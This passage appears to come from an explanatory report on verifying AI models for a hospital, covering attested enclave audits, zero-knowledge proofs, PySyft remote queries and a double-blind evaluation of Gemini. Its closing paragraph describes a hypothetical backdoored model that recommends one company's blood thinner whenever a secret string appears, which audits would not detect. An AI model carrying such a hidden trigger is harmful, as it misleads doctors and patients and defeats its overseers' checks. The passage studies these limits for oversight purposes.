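*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build the same kind of audit as above. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score, along with hashes of the model and the test. Later, each reply to a customer comes with a signed statement linking the prompt and the reply to the model that received that score.

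Their prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics card. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, so a 600-token summary would have taken over five minutes. Most of the added expense and time came from using ordinary processors. Newer graphics cards can run enclaves themselves, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing overhead at less than 5%. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

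An enclave is more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof but requires more trust. Both depend on mathematical assumptions and a correct program, but an enclave also depends on the chip's manufacturer, and its protection fails if the secret keys leak. Schnabl and colleagues mention attacks that have broken enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as a program's timing. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others must be able to recheck, and enclaves where everyone already trusts the hardware. For 20,000 routine summaries a year, the enclave is the more realistic choice.

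### Putting questions to private systems

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, free software that lets outsiders run a program on data they cannot see. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes how an evaluator used PySyft to study private training data. The evaluator received invented data in the same format as the real data, wrote a program and tested it on that data, then sent the program to the developer for review. In this arrangement, the developer runs an approved program on the real data and returns only the answer. The hospital could use this method to count its summaries in a training set, but the developer could refuse the request.

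Social media companies tried the software first. OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, reports that LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data from its recommendation system in a 2023 pilot. The video site Dailymotion also took part. Four researchers gained access across the two companies, according to the UK government's page *OpenMined*.

In 2024, OpenMined combined PySyft with enclaves in a small test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The test used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and five rows of public data. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a more serious trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, in which outsiders tested Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the institute that promotes confidential audits, used safety prompts that had not been exposed to any model before, and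 Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts of its own. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

The trial showed that a leading company would put a commercial model into such a system, but outsiders still had to take much on trust. Google's software for running the model contained private code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Evaluators also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them. They found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does. Their report gives no test scores, so customers cannot use it to judge how safe the model is.

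### What the hospital could settle now

The hospital has the best prospect of answering its third question, whether the model its doctors tested wrote a given draft. If the hospital rented an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company could use Sable to prove this for 100 randomly chosen drafts a month for about $9. A closed developer could show it by running its model in an enclave and signing every answer. But only the developer, or the company running the model, can produce this evidence.

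An enclave could also help with the fourth question. The hospital would load its 10,000 summaries and the 1,000 exam questions, the developer would load its training data, and a program both had agreed on would report only the number of matches. Because the program could read the full text, it could search for shared runs of 13 tokens. This would find summaries with altered dates or names, which a comparison of whole-document hashes would miss. The program could still miss a thorough paraphrase. The developer could also leave out the contractor's files, since there is no practical way to prove that the enclave holds all the data used to train the model.

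Proofs would help little with serious errors, because doctors still have to decide whether an omission could change a patient's treatment. South and colleagues accept that a proved result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. The hospital also cannot yet prove much about fairness between patient groups. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a company prove that its model is fair without revealing the model, but the method works for a type of network much simpler than a language model.

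None of these methods can reveal hidden behaviour, because a commitment binds the developer to a particular model, including its faults. If the committed model recommends one company's blood thinner whenever a secret string appears in the notes, the developer can still truthfully prove that the approved model produced that recommendation.
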